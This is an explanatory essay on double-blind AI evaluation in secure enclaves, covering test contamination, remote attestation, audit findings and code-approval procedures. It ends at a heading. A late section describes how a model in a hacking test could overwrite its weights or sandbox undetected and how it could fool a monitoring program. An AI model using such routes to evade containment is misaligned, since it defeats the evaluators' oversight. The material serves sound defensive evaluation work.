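# Mutual distrust between AI developers and outside evaluators when models are tested in secure enclaves

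## What the developer and the evaluator each need to be sure of

AI developers often let outside evaluators, such as government institutes, non-profits or commercial auditors, test their large models. The evaluator gives the model questions or tasks, scores the answers, and reports on what the model can do or how easily a user could get harmful material from it. The developer usually sells access to the model's answers but keeps the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, on servers it controls, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

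The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the evaluator wants to do the same with its test questions. A model that has trained on the questions can recall the answers, and some questions, such as those about weapons, contain dangerous information. One proposed remedy is to run the test inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated computing environment that encrypts its memory and can prove to a remote party what software it started with. Proponents call this double-blind evaluation because the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tested the approach with public stand-ins in 2024 and, with partners, on a proprietary Google DeepMind model in 2026.

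### Testing through an interface, or handing over the weights

Most outside testing goes through an application programming interface (API), the kind of connection that paying customers use. The evaluator sends questions to the developer's servers and gets answers back. The weights stay with the developer, but the servers have to read each question in plain text to answer it, so the developer can read and store it too. The evaluator also learns fairly little this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to sending questions and receiving answers, though a few bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, have had more. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades levels of access and places this sort of testing, with minimal time and limited background information,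 at the level that supports "no more than basic assurance".

Alternatively, the evaluator could take a copy of the weights and run the model on its own machine, as anyone can with an openly released model. The evaluator then never has to share its questions. But developers have strong reasons to refuse. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite national security, the risk of misuse, and training costs in the tens of millions of dollars for the leading models of the time. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report that some evaluators get weights for high-stakes work that needs them, such as probing the model's internal activations. They know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading developer's unencrypted weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

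*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) sorts testing arrangements by who must trust whom. When the evaluator tests the model through an interface, the evaluator must trust the developer not to train on the questions. When the evaluator hosts the model, everyone else must trust the evaluator to run the test correctly, and the owner of a proprietary model would also have to trust the evaluator with the weights. A third party could host both the weights and the questions, but both sides would then have to trust that third party.

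### What leaked questions do to a score

How much an evaluator loses when its questions leak depends on how often they appear in the model's training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the questions and solutions from the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Up to ten copies had almost no effect on accuracy, but around 100 copies raised it to the ceiling. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions rather than learned mathematics. The largest model had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, so the threshold of 100 can't be assumed to hold for a commercial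 model.

Questions that a developer has logged would more plausibly enter training through fine-tuning, the later and more targeted stage, where much less exposure is enough to inflate scores. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed copies of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test questions. They measured how much better each copy did on the original wording than on a paraphrase, and subtracted the same gap for the untouched model. A single pass over the test questions produced an advantage of about 6 percentage points, and the standard leak produced about 19. Fine-tuning on the legitimate practice questions alone produced no advantage.

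There is also direct evidence that released models have been exposed to test questions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) let four openly released base models keep writing after they had answered a test question, then searched the output for other questions from the same test that appeared nowhere in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, each with its reference solution. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. That correction is probably too large, since the model might have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them before. Two of the other models lost less than two points. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*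 (2026) reports that proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce reference fixes or task text for some problems in that benchmark.

Xiao and Cheng also give the best reason to worry less. Scoring 47 public models on paraphrased questions barely changed their ranking (a rank correlation of 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. Contamination had spread fairly evenly, so it raised all the scores without changing the order much. But when they placed a deliberately contaminated model among clean ones on a mathematics benchmark, it fell 10 places under paraphrased scoring, and a more heavily trained one fell 17. A private test that leaks through one developer's interface is much more like the second case, because only that developer has seen the questions. Safety evaluators also often care about the score itself rather than the rank. If the test measures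 refusals, a developer could train the model to refuse exactly those prompts, and the result would be falsely reassuring.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from public benchmarks. The main figure for leaks through an interface, which Rajore and colleagues take from an earlier survey, is an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 while testing them. The estimate counts samples sent under terms that allowed OpenAI to reuse them, but it does not show that the company trained on any.

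### Why a promise not to log leaves a gap

Developers and evaluators usually manage their distrust through contracts, which sometimes include "zero data retention", meaning that the developer agrees not to store what passes through its interface. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI make a similar commitment not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside test run without the evaluator's express permission. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

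The evaluator cannot see whether the developer keeps its promise not to retain test data. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that anyone outside could verify a zero-retention policy, and they find it unclear whether developers apply such policies to outside evaluations. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark responded by splitting their questions. They test commercial models through interfaces on a "semi-private" set, which they accept may leak, and withhold a fully private set from those tests.

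The protection of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, depended largely on a promise from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has access to both problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch withholds. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the material. Neither account suggests that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders reading its scores could not check. The withheld solutions were the only protection that did not depend on OpenAI's conduct.

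Trask and colleagues stress that even a developer acting in good faith can accidentally let test questions into a later training run, despite a contract and a no-logging system. A developer that wants to filter them out may struggle to recognise them among everything else users send. A contract also mainly helps a party that can prove a breach, and Xiao and Cheng note that a determined provider can evade all existing methods of detecting contamination. The developer, for its part, might well find out that an evaluator had lost the model's weights, but damages would not undo the loss.

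The evaluator's weaker bargaining position makes this worse. Outside testing still depends largely on voluntary agreements, and Bucknall and colleagues observe that a developer can refuse if it dislikes the evaluator's terms. They also warn that a badly drafted legal duty to accept testing could shift too much power to the evaluator and put the developer's model weights at risk.

### Five assurances

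An arrangement that replaced these promises would have to give the two parties the following assurances.

1. **The weights do not leave.** The developer needs to know that nobody can copy the weights out of the place where the test runs. The same goes for internal signals, such as activations, to the extent that someone could use them to reconstruct the model.
2. **The developer's code and architecture stay hidden.** The number and type of layers, the program that runs the model and the way it selects its output are all trade secrets. A rival could build on them without ever touching the weights.
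3. **The evaluator's questions and methods stay hidden.** This covers the scoring rules as well as the questions. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe the danger as "teaching to the test", and a developer that knows only what the evaluator will count can already tune for it. Bucknall and colleagues compare Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the conditions of the official emissions test and ran the emission controls properly only then.
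4. **The model tested is the one deployed.** A developer has a commercial motive to submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more obliging one. It would not need Volkswagen's ingenuity, since it generally knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.
5. **The results are complete and unaltered.** The evaluator needs to know that nobody changed an answer, deleted a log or dropped an unwelcome run. The developer needs to know that the published score is the one its model earned.

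Neither of the usual arrangements provides all five.

| Assurance | Testing through the developer's interface | Handing the weights to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights do not leave | Yes | No |
| 2. Code and architecture stay hidden | Largely | No, the evaluator needs them to run the model |
| 3. Questions and methods stay hidden | Only on the developer's word | Yes |
| 4. Model tested is the one deployed | Only on the developer's word | Only on the developer's word |
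| 5. Results complete and unaltered | The evaluator keeps the answers but cannot rule out interference on the servers | The developer relies on the evaluator's account |

Even an evaluator that holds a complete copy of the weights cannot tell from them whether customers are getting the same model (fourth row).

### When one side requires what the other keeps private

Bucknall and colleagues give the conflict a formal definition. Let M be the model's owner, that is, the developer, and E the evaluator. Each has a set of information that it knows, I_M and I_E, and the two sets may overlap. Within its own set each party has a private set, P_M or P_E, that it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a set of required information, R_M or R_E, which it may demand from the other so that the evaluation can go ahead. A privacy problem exists if

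P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ or P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

in other words, if at least one party requires something that the other keeps private. If both intersections contain something, there is a mutual privacy problem.

Suppose that an evaluator has 200 questions about handling dangerous pathogens and wants to put them to a proprietary model on a shared machine. The developer's private set is {weights, inference code}, the inference code being the program that runs the model. The evaluator's is {questions, scoring rules, activity log}, and the log is private because it records every question. The evaluator requires {version number, inference code}: the version number so that it can say which model it tested, and the code so that it can check that the program will not send the questions elsewhere. The developer requires {activity log}, to check that the evaluator is running the agreed test and is not trying to extract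 the weights. Then

P_M ∩ R_E = {inference code} and P_E ∩ R_M = {activity log},

and the parties have a mutual privacy problem. The weights and the questions, the two assets that everyone worries about, appear in neither intersection. The evaluator wants answers from the model and has no need to read its weights, and the developer has no need to read the questions. The conflict comes from the checking that each wants to do on the other.

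Such checking is common. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers evaluators who work inside a developer's systems, lists activity logging and anomaly detection among reasonable security terms. It also warns that an assessment could be less independent if the developer has too much control over the evaluator's access, notes or records.

In this example, the developer could do without the log if it knew that only the agreed test ran and that only the agreed results came out. The evaluator could do without the inference code if it knew that the code could not send data anywhere. Bucknall and colleagues count such assurances as information, so the assurances can replace the log and the code in the required sets. Both intersections then become empty, although neither party has given up a secret. Each assurance has to come from a source that the other side believes, so a statement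 from the party under suspicion is not enough. The three candidates in the position paper are a neutral intermediary, cryptography and hardware.

Some would say that the evaluator should not hide its methods at all. After an audit by ARC, the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour had it known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but reply that a developer can share that knowledge by giving the evaluator more access and information. They add that some wasted effort may be worth accepting for the sake of independence. That seems right for tests meant to check the developer's own claims, but less persuasive for exploratory work, where both sides are looking for the same flaws.

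### What an enclave was built to do

Understanding how an enclave could provide these assurances requires only two ideas from cryptography, hashes and encryption keys. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work out the contents from the fingerprint. An encryption key is a secret number used to scramble data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

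Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company but do not fully trust it. The cloud company is the operator, which runs the machine and has physical access to it. On an ordinary machine, the operator can read any data in memory, and it could run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back invented results. Trask and colleagues describe how an enclave deals with both dangers. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who inspects the memory finds only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. It also calculates a hash of the enclave's software and signs it with a key derived from the burned-in secrets, so that a distant customer can check which program is running before sending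 it anything. According to Trask and colleagues, the operator and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to defeat these protections, so some trust is still needed.

Speed is a large part of the appeal of enclaves. When Rajore and colleagues ran Llama 2 on a test set, each sample took 0.0530 seconds on an ordinary machine that both parties would have to trust, 0.0535 seconds in an enclave, and 12.3 seconds with secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method in which the parties compute jointly on data that neither reveals. The cryptographic method also required about 199,000 gigabytes of traffic for the full test. It assumes that everyone knows the model's architecture, which rules out assurance 2.

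In a double-blind evaluation, however, two customers share one enclave and distrust each other. Memory encryption keeps the operator out, but it doesn't stop a program inside the enclave from copying the evaluator's questions to the developer over the network. The chip would encrypt that program's memory and sign its hash like any other's. The software therefore has to protect the two customers from each other, and both need to know what it does before they send it their secrets.

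Trask and colleagues give the simple case of two millionaires who want to learn who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the signed hash, then send in their balances. This works because each can read the whole program and contributes only a number. In a model evaluation, the developer has to contribute code as well as weights, the evaluator may have to contribute code as well as questions, and each may want to hide that code from the other.

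## How two parties check the same enclave before sending it secrets

The two millionaires trusted their enclave because each compared a signed hash with the one they expected. Engineers call this procedure remote attestation. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, describes it as a way for users to verify that their software is running unmodified in a genuine enclave. A signed hash alone is not enough, because a cheat could fake the hardware or swap the software.

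### From the chip's key to the release of a secret

Suppose for now that only the evaluator has a secret, and it wants to send 200 test questions to an enclave on a rented server. Trask and colleagues describe the following steps.

1. The chip derives a private signing key from the secret numbers that its vendor, such as Intel or AMD, burned into it. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
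2. The vendor publishes a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to one of its genuine chips. Without the certificate, a cheat could make up a key on a laptop and sign whatever they liked.
3. As the enclave starts, each layer of software measures the next one, meaning that it hashes it, before handing over control. The layers run from the firmware, the low-level code that starts the machine, through the operating system to the program that will run the test.
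4. The evaluator sends the enclave a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and the enclave puts it in the report. An old report would contain the wrong number, so the operator cannot record a report from a well-behaved enclave and replay it later.
5. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys when it starts and puts the public one in the report. The evaluator uses that key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Otherwise the operator could pass on a genuine report from one machine and collect the questions on another.
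6. The evaluator checks the report's signature, the certificate and the nonce. It then compares the measurements with its reference values, the measurements it expects to see if the agreed software is running.
7. If everything matches, the evaluator sends the questions. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

The measurements have to summarise a long sequence of files in very little space. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a Greek security company's study of enclaves on Google Cloud, explains how Intel's chips store them. One register records the enclave's initial contents, usually its firmware, and four runtime registers record what happens during and after start-up. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a runtime register. It can only extend the register, so that

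R_new = H(R_old ‖ m),

where R_old is the current value, m is the hash of the next item, ‖ means placing one value after the other, and H is a hash function. If a register starts at zero and the machine loads an operating system kernel with hash k and then some start-up files with hash s, the final value is H(H(0 ‖ k) ‖ s). An evaluator that has the same kernel and files can calculate that value in advance. Changing one byte of the kernel changes k and therefore the final value, and nobody can feasibly find a later entry that would bring the old value back.

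### Two parties and one machine

In a double-blind evaluation, both sides run these checks. Trask and colleagues have one party launch the enclave and pay for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege. The developer and the evaluator then each request a report using their own nonce. The two reports contain different nonces but the same measurements and the same temporary public key. Because the key is the same, the parties know they have reached the same running enclave and not two copies of it.

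The developer and the evaluator each compare the enclave's measurements with their own reference values, so neither has to rely on the other's check. If both are satisfied, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved the code that will handle the weights and questions. A party that finds a mismatch can withdraw without having sent its secret.

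Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes much the same arrangement for a commercial service, in which a model's provider and its user both check the enclave. Red Hat calls this mutual attestation, a name that can mislead because the two parties do not check each other. The developer learns nothing about the evaluator's honesty, but it doesn't need to if the software keeps even a dishonest evaluator from reaching the weights.

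The developer can encrypt the weights and store them almost anywhere before attestation, then release only the decryption key afterward. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a reference design. A key management service stores the key and enforces rules about who may use it. The enclave copies in the encrypted weights, opens a secure connection to the service and sends its attestation report. The service checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's temporary public key, and sends it back. Only the enclave can read the reply, so the weights are never unencrypted outside its protected memory.

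The weights are then only as safe as the key service, and the white paper compares three places to put it. The most convenient is the cloud company's key service, in the developer's account. But the cloud company could then get around the access rules, and an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could edit those rules and decrypt the weights without any enclave. Running the service on the developer's own machine removes that risk, but the developer must then build the service securely and get the attestation checks right. The third option is to run the service inside the enclave, so the key never exists anywhere else. This is difficult to build on enclaves without lasting storage, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it effectively necessary for models whose theft would be most dangerous.

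Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the developer loses its assurance if another party controls the key service and only software rules restrict that party. The same reasoning applies to the evaluator. If it encrypts its questions and the developer administers the service that holds the key, somebody at the developer could expose the questions by changing a rule.

Both parties must also keep their reference values up to date. If researchers find a flaw in an approved version of the enclave software but the key service still accepts its measurements, an attacker can start that version, pass attestation with a genuine report, and use the flaw to take the weights. Removing old values therefore matters as much as adding new ones. The parties should also refuse to release anything to an enclave in debug mode, which lets someone outside the enclave watch the program run.

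### Why both sides need to rebuild the software

A matching hash shows only that the enclave is running the same file that produced the reference value. If the developer supplied that file, the evaluator knows that the enclave is running the developer's program, but not what that program does. Publishing the source code isn't enough to show this, because the developer could have compiled a different version.

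Reproducible builds close this gap. Everyone who compiles the same source with the same instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and therefore the same hash. The evaluator can read the source, compile it, and use the resulting hash as its reference value, or ask someone it trusts to do so. Trask and colleagues point out that all honest rebuilders get the same hash, so one rebuilder publishing a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

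Pattern Labs and Anthropic reach the same conclusion by considering the risk that if either side alone controls the build, the other cannot rule out a hidden function that leaks its data. Every stage of the build has to be reproducible, which usually includes compiling the program, packaging it with the files it needs, and turning the package into an enclave image. If the parties cannot achieve that, they can use analysis tools to compare the compiled file with the source, or use a program that a third party has built and others have checked. The main enclave program need not contain any secrets, so both sides can read it. In the white paper's design, it is a general-purpose loader that the developer can reuse for other models.

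Some of the software underneath that program is much harder to check.

| Layer | Supplier | Can an outsider rebuild it and get the same hash? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor microcode and security firmware | Chip vendor | No. Trask and colleagues note that the source is closed |
| TDX module, which isolates enclaves on Intel chips | Intel | CENSUS found no official method in April 2025 |
| Start-up firmware of an enclave on Google Cloud | Google | No. CENSUS could check the published file but had no source code for it |
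| Operating system of Confidential Space, Google's enclave product | Google | No. Trask and colleagues explain that the source is open but each build requires Google's private signing keys |
| Quoting enclave, which signs reports on Intel machines | Intel | Yes. CENSUS rebuilt it and got the same hash |
| The program that runs the test | The two parties | Yes, if they design the build for it |

Trask and colleagues give two reasonable arguments for trusting the closed chip firmware. The parties already rely on the same vendor to certify the chip's signatures. The vendor also ships identical firmware to every customer, so an operator cannot give one evaluator a doctored version. These arguments address tampering by the operator, but not a flaw or back door that the vendor ships to everyone.

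Working out what an enclave's measurements should be takes some work even when the software is open. CENSUS calculated expected measurements for a standard Ubuntu Linux image and compared them with those from a live enclave. One runtime register matched. The team did not calculate the value of another, because events during start-up make it harder to predict. An evaluator that wants a reference value for every register would have to account for those events too.

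### Chip vendor, operator and verifier

Attestation involves the operator, a chip vendor and a verifier. The vendor makes the chip and certifies its key. The verifier checks the report and says whether it is valid.

Each party in a double-blind evaluation can verify the enclave's report itself. CENSUS did this by downloading Intel's certificates, lists of revoked certificates and current security information, then running the checks itself. It also tried Intel Trust Authority, an online service that examines the report and returns a signed verdict. The service saves a good deal of work, but users who accept its verdict without comparing it with the original report are trusting the service instead of the chip. CENSUS found an apparently innocent bug during these tests and cites it as a reason not to rely on the verdict alone.

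One company often has more than one of these roles. Intel makes the processor and runs the Trust Authority. NVIDIA makes graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of a model's calculations, and runs a service that verifies the GPUs' reports. Google is both operator and verifier for Confidential Space, which runs on Google's own machines. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* explains that Google Cloud Attestation checks Confidential Space's measurements.

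An operator cannot forge the chip's signature, so it should need the chip vendor's help to cheat. But if the evaluator sees only the operator's verdict, the operator could, without the vendor's help, approve an enclave running something else. The protocol that Trask and colleagues recommend avoids this by having each participant independently verify the report, although their 2026 pilot relied on Google's services to sign and verify it.

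The developer and the evaluator also have to trust the chip vendor. According to CENSUS, Intel keeps a copy of one of the two secret numbers in each processor, and its certification service can derive the private key that certifies the chip's reports. Intel could therefore re-sign an altered report, and the chain of certificates would still look valid. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but no check by either party would reveal it.

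### What attestation missed at WhatsApp

An enclave can leak data even when its report passes every check. The clearest public example comes from WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, which uses a language model inside enclaves to summarise users' messages without letting Meta read them. An evaluator faces a similar threat when a developer operates the machine, because the people best placed to attack the enclave work for the company that runs it.

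*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of the system that six consultants from the security company Trail of Bits did for Meta in February 2025, before its launch. They had full access to the source code and found 28 problems, eight of which they rated as high severity. All eight concern what the attestation covered or how the other side checked it.

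| Part of attestation | Fault in WhatsApp's system | Status in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Unmeasured configuration files could make the enclave load an insider's code | Fixed |
| Measurement | Unmeasured hardware tables could give fake devices access to the enclave's memory | Fixed |
| Nonce | The app supplied none, so an old report stayed usable | Fixed |
| Certificate | The app did not check the firmware's patch level against AMD's certificate | Fixed |
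| Certificate | The app accepted any certified AMD chip, including those whose keys had leaked | Partly fixed |
| Reference values | The app accepted measurements from test logs that nobody monitored | Fixed |
| Reproducible build | Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave software | Partly fixed |
| GPU | The system did not verify the GPU's attestation | Fixed |

The two measurement faults are the most worrying for an evaluator that plans only to compare hashes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (TEE, or trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave) explains that the system loaded certain configuration files after it had taken the measurement. Someone at Meta could have used one of these files to run their own code inside the enclave, and the attestation report would still have been valid. Meta now restricts what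 the files may contain. To find such a fault, an evaluator has to read the source code and check what else the program takes in after start-up.

Because the reports lacked a nonce, an attacker who extracted an enclave's temporary private key once could have kept using it indefinitely with the matching report. The attacker could then have run, from anywhere, a fake server that WhatsApp's users would accept as genuine. Meta fixed this by tying each report to a random value from the user's connection.

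The patch-level fault was that WhatsApp's app read the firmware version from a field in the report, which compromised old firmware could have filled in with any number. The app should have checked which key signed the report. AMD's chips derive a different signing key for each version of their security firmware. Firmware at one version can derive the keys for older versions but not for newer ones, so a signature made with the key for version 8 shows that the firmware is at version 8 or later. Trask and colleagues' claim that a platform cannot misreport its firmware depends on the parties making this check.

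Two faults are only partly fixed. The first is that AMD was still issuing certificates for chips whose signing keys researchers had extracted through physical attacks and published, so a report signed with a leaked key looked genuine. Meta responded by publishing a list of its authorised machines in an external log. The second is the lack of reproducible builds. Hess and colleagues warn that changing a single instruction in one program could be enough to plant a back door, and that one Meta engineer could have done this in the system they first examined with little chance of discovery. Meta introduced automatic builds that record where each file came from, but outsiders still cannot rebuild the whole image.

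In the audit, Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could see user data during processing. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits attributes the faults to this system's implementation, not to enclaves in general, but expects other teams to repeat them. A developer and an evaluator setting up an enclave for one short test will probably have less time for review than Meta did.

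### Tying the GPU's report to the processor's

A large model needs a GPU as well as an ordinary processor (CPU), and each chip signs its own report with its own key. The evaluator might receive valid reports from both chips without proof that they are in the same machine.

CENSUS tested whether it could link the CPU and GPU reports on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, a setup similar to the one Trask and colleagues later used. Intel's service offered a combined check, but it did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so the team linked the reports by hand. The user sends a nonce to a server program in the enclave. The program creates a certificate for its connection and puts the nonce and a hash of the certificate into the CPU's report. After verifying this report, the user reconnects and checks that the program presents the same certificate. The program then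 collects the GPU's report, has NVIDIA's service verify it, and sends the signed result to the user over that connection. If the result is also valid, the user sends the data over the same connection.

The link works, but it depends on the server program. The program both picks the nonce for the GPU's report and collects the report, so the user has to trust the program to get the report from the GPU in that machine. The CPU's measurements therefore need to cover the program, or an operator could replace it with one that fetches a report from a GPU elsewhere.

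The checks also need to cover the driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU. CENSUS found that the GPU's report includes hashes of the GPU's firmware but gives no guarantee about the driver that loaded it. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted link between the CPU and GPU while the GPU still produced a valid report. NVIDIA now describes its verification service as checking the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements, but the parties would still have to confirm that those measurements include the driver they agreed on.

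### Whether attestation would catch a model that changed itself

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain very capable models during tests of skills such as hacking. They write that if a model tried to alter its weights, its sandbox (the restricted area where it runs) or its harness (the program that gives it tasks and tools), the enclave's hash would no longer match and the instance "would immediately come to a halt".

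By default, attestation does not detect ordinary writes to an enclave's memory after launch. Suppose a model in a hacking test finds a flaw in its sandbox and overwrites part of its own weights in memory. The register for the enclave's initial contents was set at launch and does not change. The runtime registers change only when software extends them, which an ordinary write to memory does not do. If the evaluator then asked for a new report, it would see the same measurements as before.

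In the paper's design, the weights also arrive after attestation, over an encrypted connection, so the launch measurement covers the program that receives the weights but cannot cover the weights themselves. Similarly, ANSSI notes that an enclave can start with a small unencrypted program and then fetch more code from encrypted storage, in which case the launch measurement covers only the small program.

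NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", so someone would also have to request a second report to check the enclave again. By the time a model could misbehave, both parties would already have released their secrets. The distant parties, not the chip, compare the chip's measurements with the reference values. If they find a mismatch, they can withhold further secrets, but the mismatch does not stop a program that is already running.

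Trask and colleagues give a counterexample to their own claim. They warn that if an enclave accepted remote logins, an administrator could log in and change the code after the enclave had disclosed its signed hash. A model that gained similar access could do the same. The WhatsApp audit found another way for an enclave to run altered code while its report remained valid.

The claim may come from confusion about whom an enclave keeps out. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* defines code integrity as meaning that unauthorised entities cannot add, remove or alter code in the enclave. That describes protection from the operator and from other programs on the machine well, but a model under test is already inside the enclave. If it takes over the program that runs it, it acts with that program's permissions.

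Engineers could build something closer to what the paper describes. The loader could hash the weights as they arrive and extend a runtime register with the hash. This would at least record which weights the test began with. The operating system could check each block of a file against a stored hash whenever it reads the block, as CENSUS suggests for protecting the GPU driver. A monitoring program could hash the weights in memory again at intervals and shut the enclave down if they had changed. The monitor would have to run where the model could not reach it, because a model that controlled it could give it an unaltered copy of the weights to hash. Without such additions, if a model altered measured files on disk, attestation would detect the change only if the enclave restarted and one of the parties checked it again.

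## How each side can let the other's hidden code touch its secrets

The two millionaires could trust their shared program because both had read it. If the developer hides some of its inference code and the evaluator hides some of its scoring code, each side has to approve a program it cannot fully read. The inference code needs the questions to answer them, and the scoring code runs on the same machine as the weights, so either piece of code could copy out the other side's secret.

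Because the hidden code, like the weights, arrives after launch, the launch measurement doesn't cover it. Trail of Bits warns against trusting anything unmeasured, so the measured program that receives the code has to check it.

### Doing without hidden code

The simplest approach is to make all the code visible. ManaTEE, an open-source system that began at TikTok, keeps only the model secret. Sun and Choi write in *ManaTEE* that the model's owner and its partner agree on an evaluation script, and the enclave signs the result together with hashes of the model and the script. The partner can then check that the agreed script produced the result. In OpenMined's 2024 test, both parties likewise reviewed and signed everything that would run, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. Showing the model's architecture revealed no secrets because the model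 was GPT-2, which is public.

This works well for a standard benchmark on a model with a well-known design. But an evaluator that shows its script reveals its scoring rules, and a developer with a proprietary architecture would have to disclose it.

An evaluator studying the model's internals could choose from a fixed set of measurements instead of bringing its own code. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for this, with controls on what leaves the enclave. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried something similar on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that running in an enclave slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with the measuring tools attached. The tools made the CPU send instructions to the GPU one at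 a time, and the enclave has to encrypt that traffic. A fixed set of measurements removes the need for hidden code from the evaluator, but the developer's hidden inference code still has to run in the enclave.

### From mock assets to shutdown

Trask and colleagues propose a procedure that allows both sides to hide code. It uses PySyft, OpenMined's open-source library, to manage the submission, approval and running of code, and syft-restrict to check the hidden parts. The procedure begins once both sides have verified the enclave's attestation report.

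1. Each party can share a mock version of its asset, a fake with the same structure as the real one but none of its contents. The evaluator might get a toy model that accepts and returns text in the right format, and the developer might get 200 invented questions.
2. Each party writes its code against the other's mock and fixes any errors. If the model has a standard interface, the parties can skip the mocks and simply name the interface.
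3. Each party uploads its code and its real assets to the enclave, and redacts the parts of the code that it wants to keep secret.
4. Syft-restrict checks that the redacted parts call only functions on an allow-list, a fixed set of functions that cannot send data out of the enclave.
5. Each party receives the other's redacted code with a statement that it passed the check. It reads the visible part and approves or refuses.
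6. If both approve, the enclave runs the code on the real assets and releases the result to one party or both, as they chose at submission.
7. The enclave shuts down.

Mocks help programmers write software for assets that the other organisation can't show them, which OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists among the problems encountered in earlier pilots. A programmer can use a mock to test whether the code runs, but not whether it works well on the real asset. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, encountered this limitation when it worked with OpenMined to search a private training dataset for text about three biological agents. The evaluator wrote a keyword search against mock data, then ran it on more than 200,000 real documents. The search found 79% of the documents about one soil bacterium but only 57% of those about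 influenza. EleutherAI could measure the misses because it already knew which documents were relevant. An outside evaluator usually wouldn't know this, and EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should measure how well their method works before they run it remotely.

Joint approval gives each side a veto, but reviewers can only use it well if they understand the code. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, an account of design work for OpenMined, draws on interviews and workshops with AI labs, auditors and policy advisers between 2021 and 2023. It reports that even when the enclave's protections worked, people had trouble interpreting low-level security guarantees and agreeing on what the rules meant.

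Older versions of PySyft also relied on the reviewer alone to catch malicious code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), a security advisory, reports that version 0.9.5 and earlier did not check submitted code for dangerous operations and ran approved code inside the server's own process without isolation. If a reviewer missed one malicious line, the person who submitted it could have taken over the whole server. GitLab rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. The 2026 pilot used version 0.10.x, which the advisory does not list as affected, but the flaw is a good reason to check code automatically as well as have a person review it.

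### A short program with two redactions

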